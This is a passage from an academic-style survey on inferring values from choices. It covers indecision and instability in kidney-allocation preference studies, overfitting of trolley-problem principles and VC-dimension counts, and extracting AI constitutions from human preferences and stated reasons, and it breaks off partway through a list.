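A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two options. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts that respondents choose the first option 62% of the time in both rows, so it can't distinguish a forced answer about the mother from one about the sandwich. It also treats both answers as endorsements of the chosen option, although perhaps neither respondent endorses anything.

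Interviews suggest that such conflict is common in kidney questions. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices between patients. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, in 18 of the 20. One participant, who had to choose between giving ten more years of life to a patient with a dependent and twenty to a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

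*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether undecided people are simply indifferent. Two groups answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, and another of 62 could also answer that a coin should decide.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
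| Forced to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Allowed a coin flip | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If the people who chose the coin flip had been indifferent, their votes should have split evenly when they had to pick a patient, and the more popular patients would have received 77% of all votes. In the group that had to choose, those patients received 83%. Matching that figure would require about 71% of the coin-flip answers to go to the more popular patient, so many people who say they are undecided seem to lean one way. McElfresh and colleagues list other possible reasons for indecision. Both patients may seem equally deserving or equally undeserving, each may be better in some respect, or the respondent may not want to play god.

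### How much an undecided answer can teach

Flanigan and Si used simulated respondents to measure the loss from forced answers. Each respondent weighed five features of the candidates for a scarce good, and a program chose which pairs to ask about and estimated the weights. They repeated the tests with 40 sets of true weights. In the first test, the program assumed that respondents' errors followed the standard Bradley-Terry model, but the respondents departed from that model whenever they were undecided. The table gives the share of the available utility that the resulting rule lost, on average and in the worst possible case.

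| What undecided respondents did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the weightiest priority that favored one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually made good decisions, although the estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. A developer who only wants acceptable choices in typical cases might tolerate that error, but it is too large for someone who wants to know what the respondent values or to limit the damage in rare cases.

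In the second test, some respondents could say that they were undecided. At a moderate level of indecision, their answers brought the total error in the weights (at most 2) below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though respondents resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Discarding the questions that respondents couldn't answer left a larger error of 0.34. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. Forced choices did better only when indecision was extreme.

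An undecided answer, like Mara's verdicts of indifference, often confines the weights to a narrow band. But the simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could shrink the benefit. They add that the benefit may also be smaller when a program doesn't choose the questions.

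### The same kidney question on another day

A forced answer is also less informative if the same person would give a different one tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as years of life to be gained and number of dependents. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize. The table shows how often people gave their own most common answer to these six pairs.

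| Study | People | Three easy pairs | Three harder pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 19 | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Second | 52 | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the first study, each pair appeared once per session, so its figures reflect changes between days. In the second, each pair appeared twice per session, so its figures also include changes within a day. The figures also make people look more consistent than a comparison of two answers would. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

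*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and changed their answers more often when a pair involved more tradeoffs.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, and models of two different people did so for 73%. The comparison is uneven because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person drew on one session each. With so few answers, fitting errors alone cause disagreement. Even models of a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule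 without mistakes made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs.

### Noise, change or no settled ordering

The simplest explanation is that each person ranks patients in a stable order and sometimes makes a mistake. If so, people should waver mostly when they value two patients almost equally. On the harder pairs in the second study, people did answer more consistently the further apart their fitted weights put the two patients (a rank correlation of 0.54). Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average (for one pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the usual answers), so haste was not an obvious cause.

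Keswani and colleagues found that a person's answers disagreed more between sessions further apart in time, which noise alone should not cause, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). In three of four tests, a model's predictions for the least stable people also grew worse as more questions passed since its training. This could mean that those people's values were changing, or that they were getting tired and answering more carelessly. Some of the steadier people relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they had stopped reading the rest.

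Keswani and colleagues also report that the least stable people greatly changed how much importance they gave different features over the sessions. Part of this result is built into the measure, which adds up the changes between sessions and so can never fall. A person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce different fitted weights each time. A better test of changing values would compare answers to questions repeated a few minutes apart with answers to questions repeated several days apart. If values are changing, people should contradict themselves more often across days, whereas noise alone would produce the same rate of contradiction at both intervals.

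The remaining possibility is that some people have no settled ordering of the harder pairs. This would explain why they hesitate and waver most on close calls, but noise would explain it too. Nearly everyone's answers were stable enough to support an ordering when one patient was clearly ahead, but on close pairs the choices fit a stable ordering with errors about as well as they fit no ordering.

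Why a person's answers change matters to a developer who has to choose which ones to follow. If the changes are noise, averaging her answers is sensible. If her values have changed for good reasons, the latest answers should count for more. If she has no settled view, neither the average nor the latest answer represents one, and she may need more time or different questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people change, and recommend asking for reasons as well.

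### When there may be no complete ordering to find

Some philosophers think that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them is correct. In one argument for this view, a respondent cannot choose between patient A, who has a child and would gain ten years, and patient B, who has no dependents and would gain twenty. If she considered them exactly equal, one extra month of life for A should settle the matter. For many people it wouldn't. Such a respondent ranks neither patient above the other and doesn't rank them as equal, so her ordering is incomplete.

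A defender of complete orderings can answer that she does rank them but doesn't know her ranking precisely enough to notice what a month is worth. The argument against complete orderings is stronger if she has all the facts, has thought about the case at length, and still finds that the month makes no difference.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a formal account of such gaps by the philosopher Isaac Levi. An agent who can't settle on one set of weights considers a range of them, and an option is admissible if some weights in the range make it best. Suppose Mara gives honesty a weight of 5 and care any weight between 2 and 3. Comforting three patients then beats avoiding one lie, because it scores at least 6, and avoiding one lie beats comforting one patient. But comforting two patients scores between 4 and 6, so both that and avoiding one lie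 are admissible. Earlier, a range like this described what an observer didn't yet know about Mara, but on Levi's account it can be a complete description of her that no further question would narrow.

London and Mohseni add a moral reason for refusing to fix the weights. Kantian theories hold that treating a person as having a price violates that person's dignity. Someone who accepts this might be able to state an exchange rate between lives and other goods but think it wrong to do so.

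The usual reply is that people have to act. Somebody will receive the only kidney, and declining to choose is also a choice with consequences. Even if the respondent says the values are incomparable, her decision puts one patient first. The coin-flip experiment gives this reply some support, since the forced answers weren't evenly split.

A forced choice shows what an agent did in one case, but a ranking has to fit all her choices. Suppose she gives a kidney to patient A rather than patient B on Monday. On Tuesday she must choose between B and a patient exactly like A except that he would gain an extra month of life, and she chooses B. She would also choose the patient with the extra month over A. Levi's account permits each choice, but together they form a cycle, so no strict ordering fits them.

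She could avoid the circle by sticking to Monday's decision. If she did this in every case, her choices would eventually fit a complete ordering that an observer could use to predict her. But she would have created part of that ordering by choosing, much as Nozick suggested, and a different first choice could have led to a different ordering. Having to act gives her a reason to adopt a ranking, but it doesn't show that she already had one.

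London and Mohseni point out that an agent can sometimes escape a conflict between values by describing the options in more detail, without deciding how much weight each value gets. Mara may be torn between telling a patient the truth and telling a comforting lie. "Telling the truth" covers a hurried phone call and a long conversation with the family present, and the conversation may be both more honest and kinder than the lie. London and Mohseni prove that looking for such an option has some chance of success if the agent's own uncertainty allows for one, though that chance may be very small. A forced comparison prevents the search because it fixes both options in advance. When two patients need the same kidney, there may also be no better option to find.

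## Trolley principles and the overfitting of moral theories

Moral philosophers also infer rules from verdicts on single cases, but they revise the wording of a principle, whereas a developer would adjust a weight. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) describes the usual procedure. Someone proposes a principle that fits a few basic cases, someone else imagines a case that it gets wrong, and a revised principle then has to fit all of them. Each revision improves the fit to the known verdicts, but the principle may start to overfit and predict new verdicts less accurately.

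### Thomson's rule and its clauses

After rejecting Foot's principle and the rule against using people, Thomson noticed that the bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one. The surgeon does not, because organ failure threatens his five patients and his knife kills the healthy man. Somebody who props up a falling ceiling with a machine that leaks lethal fumes into another patient's room does not redirect a threat either. Thomson proposed that killing one person to save five is permissible only when it is done by redirecting an existing threat. Further cases led her to qualify this rule.

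| Case | Under the rule so far | Verdict | Clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shove a fat man off a footbridge so that the trolley hits him and stops | permissible | may not | The means must not infringe a right of the one |
| Wobble the handrail he is leaning on, so that he falls | permissible, since wobbling a rail infringes no right | may not | "Means" includes everything the wobbling has to achieve, such as toppling him |
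| Take the one workman's nail file without asking, to work the switch | impermissible | may | Only stringent rights count |

Thomson did not find the nail file verdict obvious, and adopted it because other people told her it was clear. In another case, a mayor has promised hospital patients that no trolley will ever run on the disused track where they eat lunch. He can now save five workmen by turning a trolley onto one of the patients. Thomson thought it was clear that he may not, and was surprised when some people disagreed. She concluded that they considered the patient's right less stringent than she did. Without an independent measure of stringency, people can reach either verdict about the mayor and still accept the rule, so the case cannot count against it.

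Kamm thinks Thomson's rule is too narrow. Suppose the five are sitting on a giant turntable. Turning it moves them out of the trolley's path, but their weight sets off a rockfall that kills someone else. Thomson's rule forbids turning the table because the rocks never threatened the five, but Kamm considers it permissible.

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm allows a lesser harm that results from the greater good itself, or from something that constitutes part of that good. If nothing else threatens the five, their safety consists in the trolley's moving away from them, rather than being caused by it. A bomb that stops the trolley only causes their safety, so the principle forbids setting it off if a fragment will kill a bystander.

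The loop case needs a further idea, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man on the side track. Kamm answers that turning the trolley removes every threat the five faced beforehand, and that the man's body then protects them from a new threat created by the turn.

Kamm tests this answer with two more cases, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. In the Tractor Case, the diverted trolley hits a man whose body stops the tractor. Turning the trolley does not yet make the five safe, so the principle forbids it, and Kamm thinks this may be right. In Tractor Case II, the diverted trolley also kills a man, but it stops the tractor by pressing a switch on its way. The principle forbids turning the trolley for the same reason, yet doing so seems permissible to Kamm. She attributes the failure to "generalizing from too narrow a set of cases" and revises the principle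 so that the strict condition applies only where hitting the man is itself a means of producing the good.

Kamm thinks a satisfactory principle should reflect some morally significant idea as well as match the verdicts about cases. She suggests that permissible harms substitute one person for others, while impermissible harms subordinate one person to others. This requirement limits which clauses philosophers may add to a principle only if they can tell substitution from subordination without relying on the verdict.

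### When one of the verdicts is wrong

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. As Kamm recounts the argument, Thomson imagined that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that he may not sacrifice the workman for a good deed when he could sacrifice himself instead, and that he has no duty to sacrifice himself, so he may let the five die. Thomson concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto the workman in the original case either. She then endorsed Foot's explanation of why the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, an explanation she had earlier rejected because of the bystander case.

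If Thomson was right in 2008, a single mistaken verdict had led her to reject a sound explanation for more than two decades. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, calls a method "error-fragile" when one mistake can do this much damage, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. A long list of verdicts is also likely to contain a mistake. If each of 25 verdicts independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 25 are right is only 28%.

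Williamson compares philosophers who accommodate every verdict with scientists who draw a curve through every measurement. A polynomial with *n* adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, can always pass through *n* measurements. Suppose the true relation is y = x, but y is measured as 0, 1, 3 and 3 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the third measurement is wrong. The cubic curve that fits all four points predicts −2 when x is 4. The best straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 4.5, close to the true value of 4. The faulty measurement also lies farthest from the line, whereas the cubic passes through it and gives no sign of an error.

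Williamson sees the same pattern in attempts to define knowledge. Counterexamples prompted philosophers to add conditions and alternatives to their definitions, but the longer definitions still failed in new cases. He doesn't conclude that philosophers should stop using imagined cases, just as scientists don't give up experiments because some measurements are faulty. But he doubts that greater care will remove the errors, since people's verdicts may come from shared mental shortcuts that mislead everyone in the same cases.

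A philosopher can always protect a favourite principle by blaming a mental shortcut for the verdicts that contradict it. Williamson therefore expects anyone who dismisses verdicts about knowledge this way to name the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces those verdicts. Thomson's explanation of this kind was that people tolerate the bystander turning the trolley because it seems a less drastic assault than pushing a man. Kamm tested this with a case in which an agent stops the trolley by turning a second trolley into it, and the second trolley kills somebody on the way. This agent also only turns a trolley, but Kamm doubts that people would approve.

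Philosophers can also rescue a principle by redefining its terms. Kleingeld, in *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, argues that the rule against using people merely as means can survive the loop case, given a better account of what such use involves. The new account would be an improvement if it has support from outside the trolley cases, but if its only support is that it gives the desired answer about the loop, it is just another way to adjust the principle to fit the cases.

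### Moral theories as models

In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers applies this worry to ethics in general. She distinguishes moral laws, which help to make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict which acts are right or wrong. A model takes a description of a case and returns a predicted verdict. Like biologists' model of the cell membrane, it can be useful without being strictly true. For example, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one whose actual consequences are best, and still use "choose the act with the best foreseeable consequences" as a model, because nobody can know the actual consequences in advance.

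Powers's example of an overfitted model is Kant's account of marriage. His principle that everyone must treat humanity as an end, and never merely as a means, makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant also accepted the husband's superiority to the wife. Powers suggests that we can read this as an extra clause that fits the principle to a verdict common in Kant's surroundings, that unequal marriages were unobjectionable. She does not claim that Kant actually reasoned this way. She describes four harms that come from adding such clauses:

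- The choice of clauses becomes unprincipled, and the theory gets credit for fitting verdicts that its author built into it.
- A theory that can fit anything provides no information. It may suggest a moral connection where there is none.
- The theory predicts badly. With the clause about husbands, Kant's theory would also approve of inequality in pay and public life.
- The theory no longer helps to detect bad verdicts, because it accommodates them.

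The marriage clause best illustrates the last harm. If Kant had kept his principle rigid, the common verdict on marriage would have stood out as an anomaly. Most of Kant's neighbours probably approved of other inequalities between men and women too, so the clause, unlike an ordinary overfitted principle, would have predicted their other verdicts well. Their errors were systematic, so more verdicts from the same people would have seemed to confirm the clause.

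### How many patterns of verdicts a theory can fit

We can calculate how impressive a perfect fit is, at least for theories that add up weighted features. Suppose a theory describes each case by *d* numbers, such as how many people the act saves and whether it redirects an existing threat. It multiplies each number by a weight and approves of the act if the total is positive. With *n* cases there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of verdicts, and a perfect fit is more impressive if the theory can produce fewer of them by changing its weights.

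With two features, each set of weights is a point on a plane, and each case divides the plane along a line through the origin. The act is permissible for weights on one side of the line and impermissible for those on the other. Ten cases with different lines cut the plane into 20 wedges, so only 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts can occur.

With more features, the lines become flat boundaries in a space of *d* dimensions. A new case adds a boundary, which splits in two every region it passes through. The number of regions it splits equals the number of pieces into which the old boundaries cut the new one, and the new boundary has only *d* − 1 dimensions. Writing P(n, d) for the number of patterns therefore gives

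P(n + 1, d) = P(n, d) + P(n, d − 1),

and from this it follows that

P(n, d) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Cover and Efron note that Steiner proved the theorem behind this count for two and three dimensions in 1826. The count assumes that the cases are in general position, which means that no feature list among any *d* of them is a weighted sum of the others. Trolley cases often differ in just one detail and may not meet this condition, in which case the formula gives an upper limit.

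| Cases | Possible patterns | Patterns that 5 features can fit | Patterns that 10 features can fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 32 (100%) | 32 (100%) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 (50%) | 1,024 (100%) |
| 15 | 32,768 | 2,942 (9%) | 29,826 (91%) |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,072 (1%) | 524,288 (50%) |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 25,902 (0.08%) | 5,158,260 (15%) |

A theory with as many features as cases can fit any pattern of verdicts, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. If coin tosses decided the verdicts, five features would still fit ten of them half the time. They would fit 25 verdicts only about once in 1,300 attempts, so coin tossing is a poor explanation when five features fit that many.

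The same applies to rankings. Cover showed that a weighted sum can put *n* items in any order once it has *n* − 1 features. Six features can therefore reproduce any of the 5,040 rankings of seven moral vignettes, including the rankings that Llama 4 produced by favoring one position.

A more general measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which a theory could fit every pattern of verdicts, which is five for a weighted sum of five features. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes it more loosely as the largest sample size for which a theory is "never falsifiable".

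Basu and Echenique apply the measure to theories of choice under uncertainty. In expected utility theory, an agent assigns one probability to each state of the world. In the max–min theory, the agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability least favourable to it. They report that expected utility is easy to falsify, but that the max–min theory has infinite VC dimension if there are at least three states. This means that for any sample size, there is a set of choices that the max–min theory could fit whatever the agent did, although other sets could still refute it.

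Choquet expected utility, which lets an agent give a combination of states more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights, falls between the two. According to *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018), the number of observations needed to learn an agent's preferences grows linearly with the number of states under expected utility and exponentially under Choquet expected utility.

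The number of adjustable parameters does not always measure flexibility. Williamson points out that a sine wave has only three, for its height, frequency and starting point, but can pass through all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough. The VC dimension reflects this flexibility, and is infinite for a rule that answers yes wherever a sine wave is above zero, even if only the frequency can be adjusted.

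Thomson's and Kamm's principles contain no numbers, and Williamson doubts that anyone can count the degrees of freedom in most philosophical theories. Still, the calculation shows why a short principle may be more flexible than it looks. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of a 2022 book by Kamm. A principle with five features that fitted all 25 verdicts would be impressive if its author had chosen the features in advance.

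But suppose the author had searched through 30 candidate features, such as who acts, what causes the death and whether anyone made a promise. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them. If the verdicts were decided by coin tosses, about 110 of those choices would fit all 25 on average. The published principle would mention only five features, and readers would not see how many others its author had tried.

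### Why held-out cases are harder to use in ethics

Scientists often guard against overfitting by fitting a theory to some of their data and checking its predictions against the rest. Powers doubts that ethicists can simply copy this. It isn't clear which cases they should hold back, or whether they have enough good ones to spare. A small test would also prove little, since a principle that gives the right answer in only 80% of cases would pass a test of five cases about a third of the time.

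Philosophers also know the famous cases before they propose a principle. Anyone who has read Thomson, for example, has already seen the loop case, so it cannot serve as a held-out test. New cases avoid this problem, but philosophers usually invent them to make a particular principle fail, so a principle's failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary cases.

The hardest problem is checking whether a principle's implications are correct. Anyone can check a forecast of clouds by looking at the sky, but a philosopher can check the implication that the bystander may turn the trolley only against somebody's judgment, which may contain the same error as the judgments used to build the principle. For example, held-out verdicts from Kant's neighbours would not have exposed the clause about husbands.

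This last problem disappears if the aim is to predict what a person will say, because her verdict is then what the principle has to match. An observer could collect a hundred dilemmas written by people who have never heard of Thomson's rule, record a respondent's verdicts on them, and fit a principle to half of those verdicts. How accurately the principle predicts the other half would show how well it describes her judgments. Whether it also describes what is right would depend on how reliable those judgments are.

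### Choosing cases that separate principles

Powers also rejects the scientific check of distrusting a model that disagrees with most others. Moral theories agree about easy cases, and philosophers most want to know which theory is right about the hard ones. She proposes instead that ethicists be selective about which cases they fit their theories to. As an example to follow, she offers the literature on Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Her students can invent good Gettier cases in five minutes, which suggests that a simple recipe generates them, and the cases all call for the same kind of evaluation.

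Powers recommends giving priority to moral cases with these two properties. The recipe "someone can harm one person to save many" produces both the bystander and the footbridge cases, so a theory about such choices should be tested against both. She is less sure that the recipe covers Kamm's tractors. If a theory gives a bad answer there, the mistake may have been applying it there at all. She does not intend this as a strict test, and accepts that some strange cases may matter for other reasons.

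Choosing cases by a simple recipe would make it harder for one strange verdict to distort a whole theory. But the tractor cases seem to fit Powers's recipe, since in both of them somebody can harm one person to save five. A philosopher who excluded them only after seeing a theory fail on them would gain another way to fit the data. To avoid this, the philosopher would have to settle the range of cases before comparing the theory with the verdicts.

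Excluding strange cases also discards useful evidence, because they often separate principles that agree everywhere else. Suppose a theory gives one weight to redirecting an existing threat and another to not using the victim. The bystander's case has both features and the surgeon's case has neither, so weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 all total 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Any number of further cases in which the features are both present or both absent would leave all three possibilities open. In the loop case, the agent redirects a threat but also uses the victim, so a verdict there can help to distinguish these possibilities.

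When two features always go together, being unable to tell how much weight each one carries is a failure of identification, not overfitting. Cover's formula counts the two as a single feature, so the extra one does not help the theory fit random errors, and the theory may predict new cases of the same kind perfectly. Overfitting arises when a theory is too flexible for the number of cases. More cases of the same kind will expose it, provided that the errors are independent and the theory does not gain a new clause each time. Dividing the weight between the two features instead requires a different kind of case, in which they do not go together. Kamm defends her unrealistic examples on these grounds, comparing them to experiments that scientists design so that rival theories predict different results.

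Some moral theories cannot be told apart by any invented case. *Going Algorithmic* quotes the philosopher Douglas Portmore's thesis that every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives exactly the same verdicts. For example, the counterpart of a ban on killing might rank a killing by the agent as worse, from that agent's point of view, than five deaths the agent fails to prevent. If Portmore is right, a theory and its counterpart are observationally equivalent.

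### How much simplicity should count

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treats moral intuitions as data points and moral principles as curves. He argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer. Suppose a simple principle conflicts with three of 20 intuitions and a complicated one fits them all. Suppose also that errors are independent and that, before considering the intuitions, somebody thought the simple principle a thousand times as likely as the complicated one.

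- If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the evidence favors the complicated principle by 19³, or 6,859 to 1, so it ends up ahead by about 7 to 1.
- If 20% are wrong, the evidence favors it by only 4³, or 64 to 1, and the simple principle stays ahead by about 16 to 1.

Cover's count supports Hanson's advice for random errors, because a theory with fewer features is less able to fit them. Having fewer features does not protect a theory against errors that people share. In a prejudiced society, for example, the very simple principle "only our own group matters" might fit the verdicts well. To deal with shared errors, Hanson proposes giving less weight to intuitions that have especially accidental origins or that covertly favor ourselves and our allies. He argues that many intuitions about health care have both faults, and would judge health policy by principles that fit our intuitions about other matters.

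Portmore denies that simplicity is a virtue in itself. In a draft chapter of *Kantsequentialism*, he recognizes only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He also warns against underfitting, or ignoring real patterns in the data. The formula is consistent with this view because it depends on the number of features relative to the number of cases. A theory with ten features chosen in advance that fitted 100 verdicts would be far better supported than one with five that fitted ten. If the verdicts were set by coin toss, the ten features could fit them about three times in a billion billion, and the five features could fit them half the time. On this view, simplicity is useful when verdicts are scarce, as they are in ethics, because it makes a theory easier to refute.

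Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between theories that are equal in every other relevant respect. If fit were the only other respect, this would do little to prevent overfitting. On ten cases with random verdicts, a ten-feature theory always fits perfectly, and a five-feature theory fails to half the time. When it fails, there is no tie to break, and we would choose the larger theory because of its flexibility. Powers avoids this result by also counting predictive accuracy, but she thinks that is the hardest respect for ethicists to check. Williamson gives simplicity a larger role and recommends fewer degrees of freedom even when the fit is somewhat worse.

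All of these positions assume that a verdict can be mistaken. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that the most natural reason for wanting moral theories to be simple as well as intuitive presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that our intuitions can get right or wrong. Without such truths, we may not be justified in overruling an intuition to make a theory simpler. An observer who only wants to describe a respondent's values can still prefer simple theories, because the respondent can make mistakes by her own standards whether or not moral truths exist.

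Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, doubt that there is any general rule to find. They hold that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Hanson cites Dancy as someone who thinks we should not doubt our intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions contain no errors, Hanson's argument for simpler principles no longer applies.

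The formal results show that an observer who assumes nothing about how features combine needs a separate verdict for every combination. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations. A theory that lets the effect of each feature depend in any way on the others therefore has a VC dimension of 32, and verdicts on 31 combinations would provide no information about the last. Particularists don't think that five features are enough to describe a case, so even this understates the difficulty. Because particularism is consistent with every possible list of verdicts, a list cannot support it just by being consistent with it, though this does not show that particularism is false.

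When people agree on new cases, that is some evidence that their verdicts follow a pattern. The people Thomson asked all agreed about the driver, and they also agreed about the surgeon and the man on the footbridge. Williamson adds that the public's verdicts on most philosophical thought experiments match those of philosophers fairly well. People who had no regular way of judging would be unlikely to agree so often. A particularist can reply that they share a skill that nobody can reduce to a short principle, like the ability to recognize a face. An observer could still learn to predict such verdicts, but would need many more examples than a theory with five features requires.

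## Teaching an AI values through examples

A language model trained on approved verdicts is in the observer's position, because it has to infer the values behind the verdicts its developer supplies. In one such verdict, a human annotator compared two answers to a user who had told a language model, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first was an apology for not speaking that language, with a request to rephrase in English. The second was an explanation that the model did not understand the words "flurk" and "glooben", with a request for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

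*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how little a bare preference reveals. The preferred answer was longer, named the words that caused the trouble and described its own purpose, so a model could learn to favor any of these features. The annotator's written explanation was that the other answer, which asked for English, seemed dismissive and "a little snarky" in tone, while the preferred one seemed more open to a playful user.

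### Extracting principles from preferences

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to turn a set of preferences into a short list of principles. Their method reverses Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train another model on those judgments. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the judgments and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

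1. A language model looks at each pair of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it votes for one answer or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program discards principles that hurt the reconstruction or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

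Language models already share many common human preferences, so they can often predict a verdict without a constitution, or list of principles. To control for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human verdicts, so that the less popular answer counted as the preferred one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts. With a constitution extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the verdicts on 65 new pairs. The constitution therefore contained a good deal of information about the verdicts, but the model still got about a third of them wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions written in the same way, so how useful a constitution is also depends on the model using it.

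A principle can predict verdicts without being anyone's reason for them. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on a large set of public votes comparing chatbots' answers. It matched 57% of the votes to which it applied. Presumably few voters wanted padding, but longer answers may also have contained more information. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that their method cannot show which principles the annotators used.

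### Asking people for their reasons

Bell and colleagues tried to narrow the possibilities by using people's explanations. Half of the principles in their "grounded" constitution came from reasons annotators had written for their preferences. A language model rewrote the reasons as general principles and summarized similar ones, and the researchers kept the principles that best predicted the preferences.

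The other half came from a separate survey in which people described how AI systems should behave. Bell and colleagues added these statements because questions of safety or fairness seldom come up in ordinary conversations with a well-trained model. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons and 11.5% of the survey statements.

In another survey, 51 people compared the grounded constitution with one that the researchers had produced from preferences alone, using Inverse Constitutional AI. Each constitution had ten principles.

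| Question | Favored the grounded constitution | Favored the preference-only constitution | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

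Participants clearly preferred the grounded constitution, but the annotators' reasons may not explain that preference. When participants explained their choices, all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the grounded constitution. Those themes were much more common in the survey statements than in the annotators' reasons. Researchers would need to test a constitution built from the reasons alone to measure what they contributed.

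The survey also measured approval, and people may approve of a constitution that misdescribes why the annotators chose as they did. A more direct test would be whether principles drawn from an annotator's reasons predict that person's later preferences better than principles inferred from their earlier preferences alone. Even without such a test, the nonsense message shows how a reason can help. If the annotator was sincere, the explanation is evidence against "more detail is better" that the preference alone could not provide.

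### Why principles need examples

If people can state their reasons, a developer could write down the principles instead of giving examples. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares writing such principles with making law and argues that they remain vague until somebody applies them. He draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that general rules have a core of clear meaning surrounded by uncertain cases. Judges settle those cases one at a time, and their decisions make the rule more definite.

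Caputo cites an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, who gave a model a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity". The model behaved fairly well, but it had to take the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so its developers could not easily predict how it would apply the principle. More specific principles gave them better control over the behaviour those principles covered.

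Examples are ambiguous. In one of Hart's cases, a man takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son cannot tell from the act alone which features to copy. He might think that the hand his father used matters, or that the rule applies to every building. A principle such as "show respect in a place of worship" would tell him why his father took off the hat, but he would need more examples to learn what else counts as respect.

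Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, measured how well examples convey a group's values. In two of their four tasks, a Llama 3.1 model predicted how most people in a given country, or most supporters of a US party, would answer survey questions. The researchers put examples in the prompt and did not retrain the model. They compared three kinds of example:

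- **Real answers** came from the group's survey responses.
- **Coherent guesses** came from a version of the model trained only to predict text. A program searched for a set of answers in which each was easy to predict from the others.
- **Less coherent guesses** were right as often as the coherent ones, but the researchers had changed some answers at random so that they fitted together less well.

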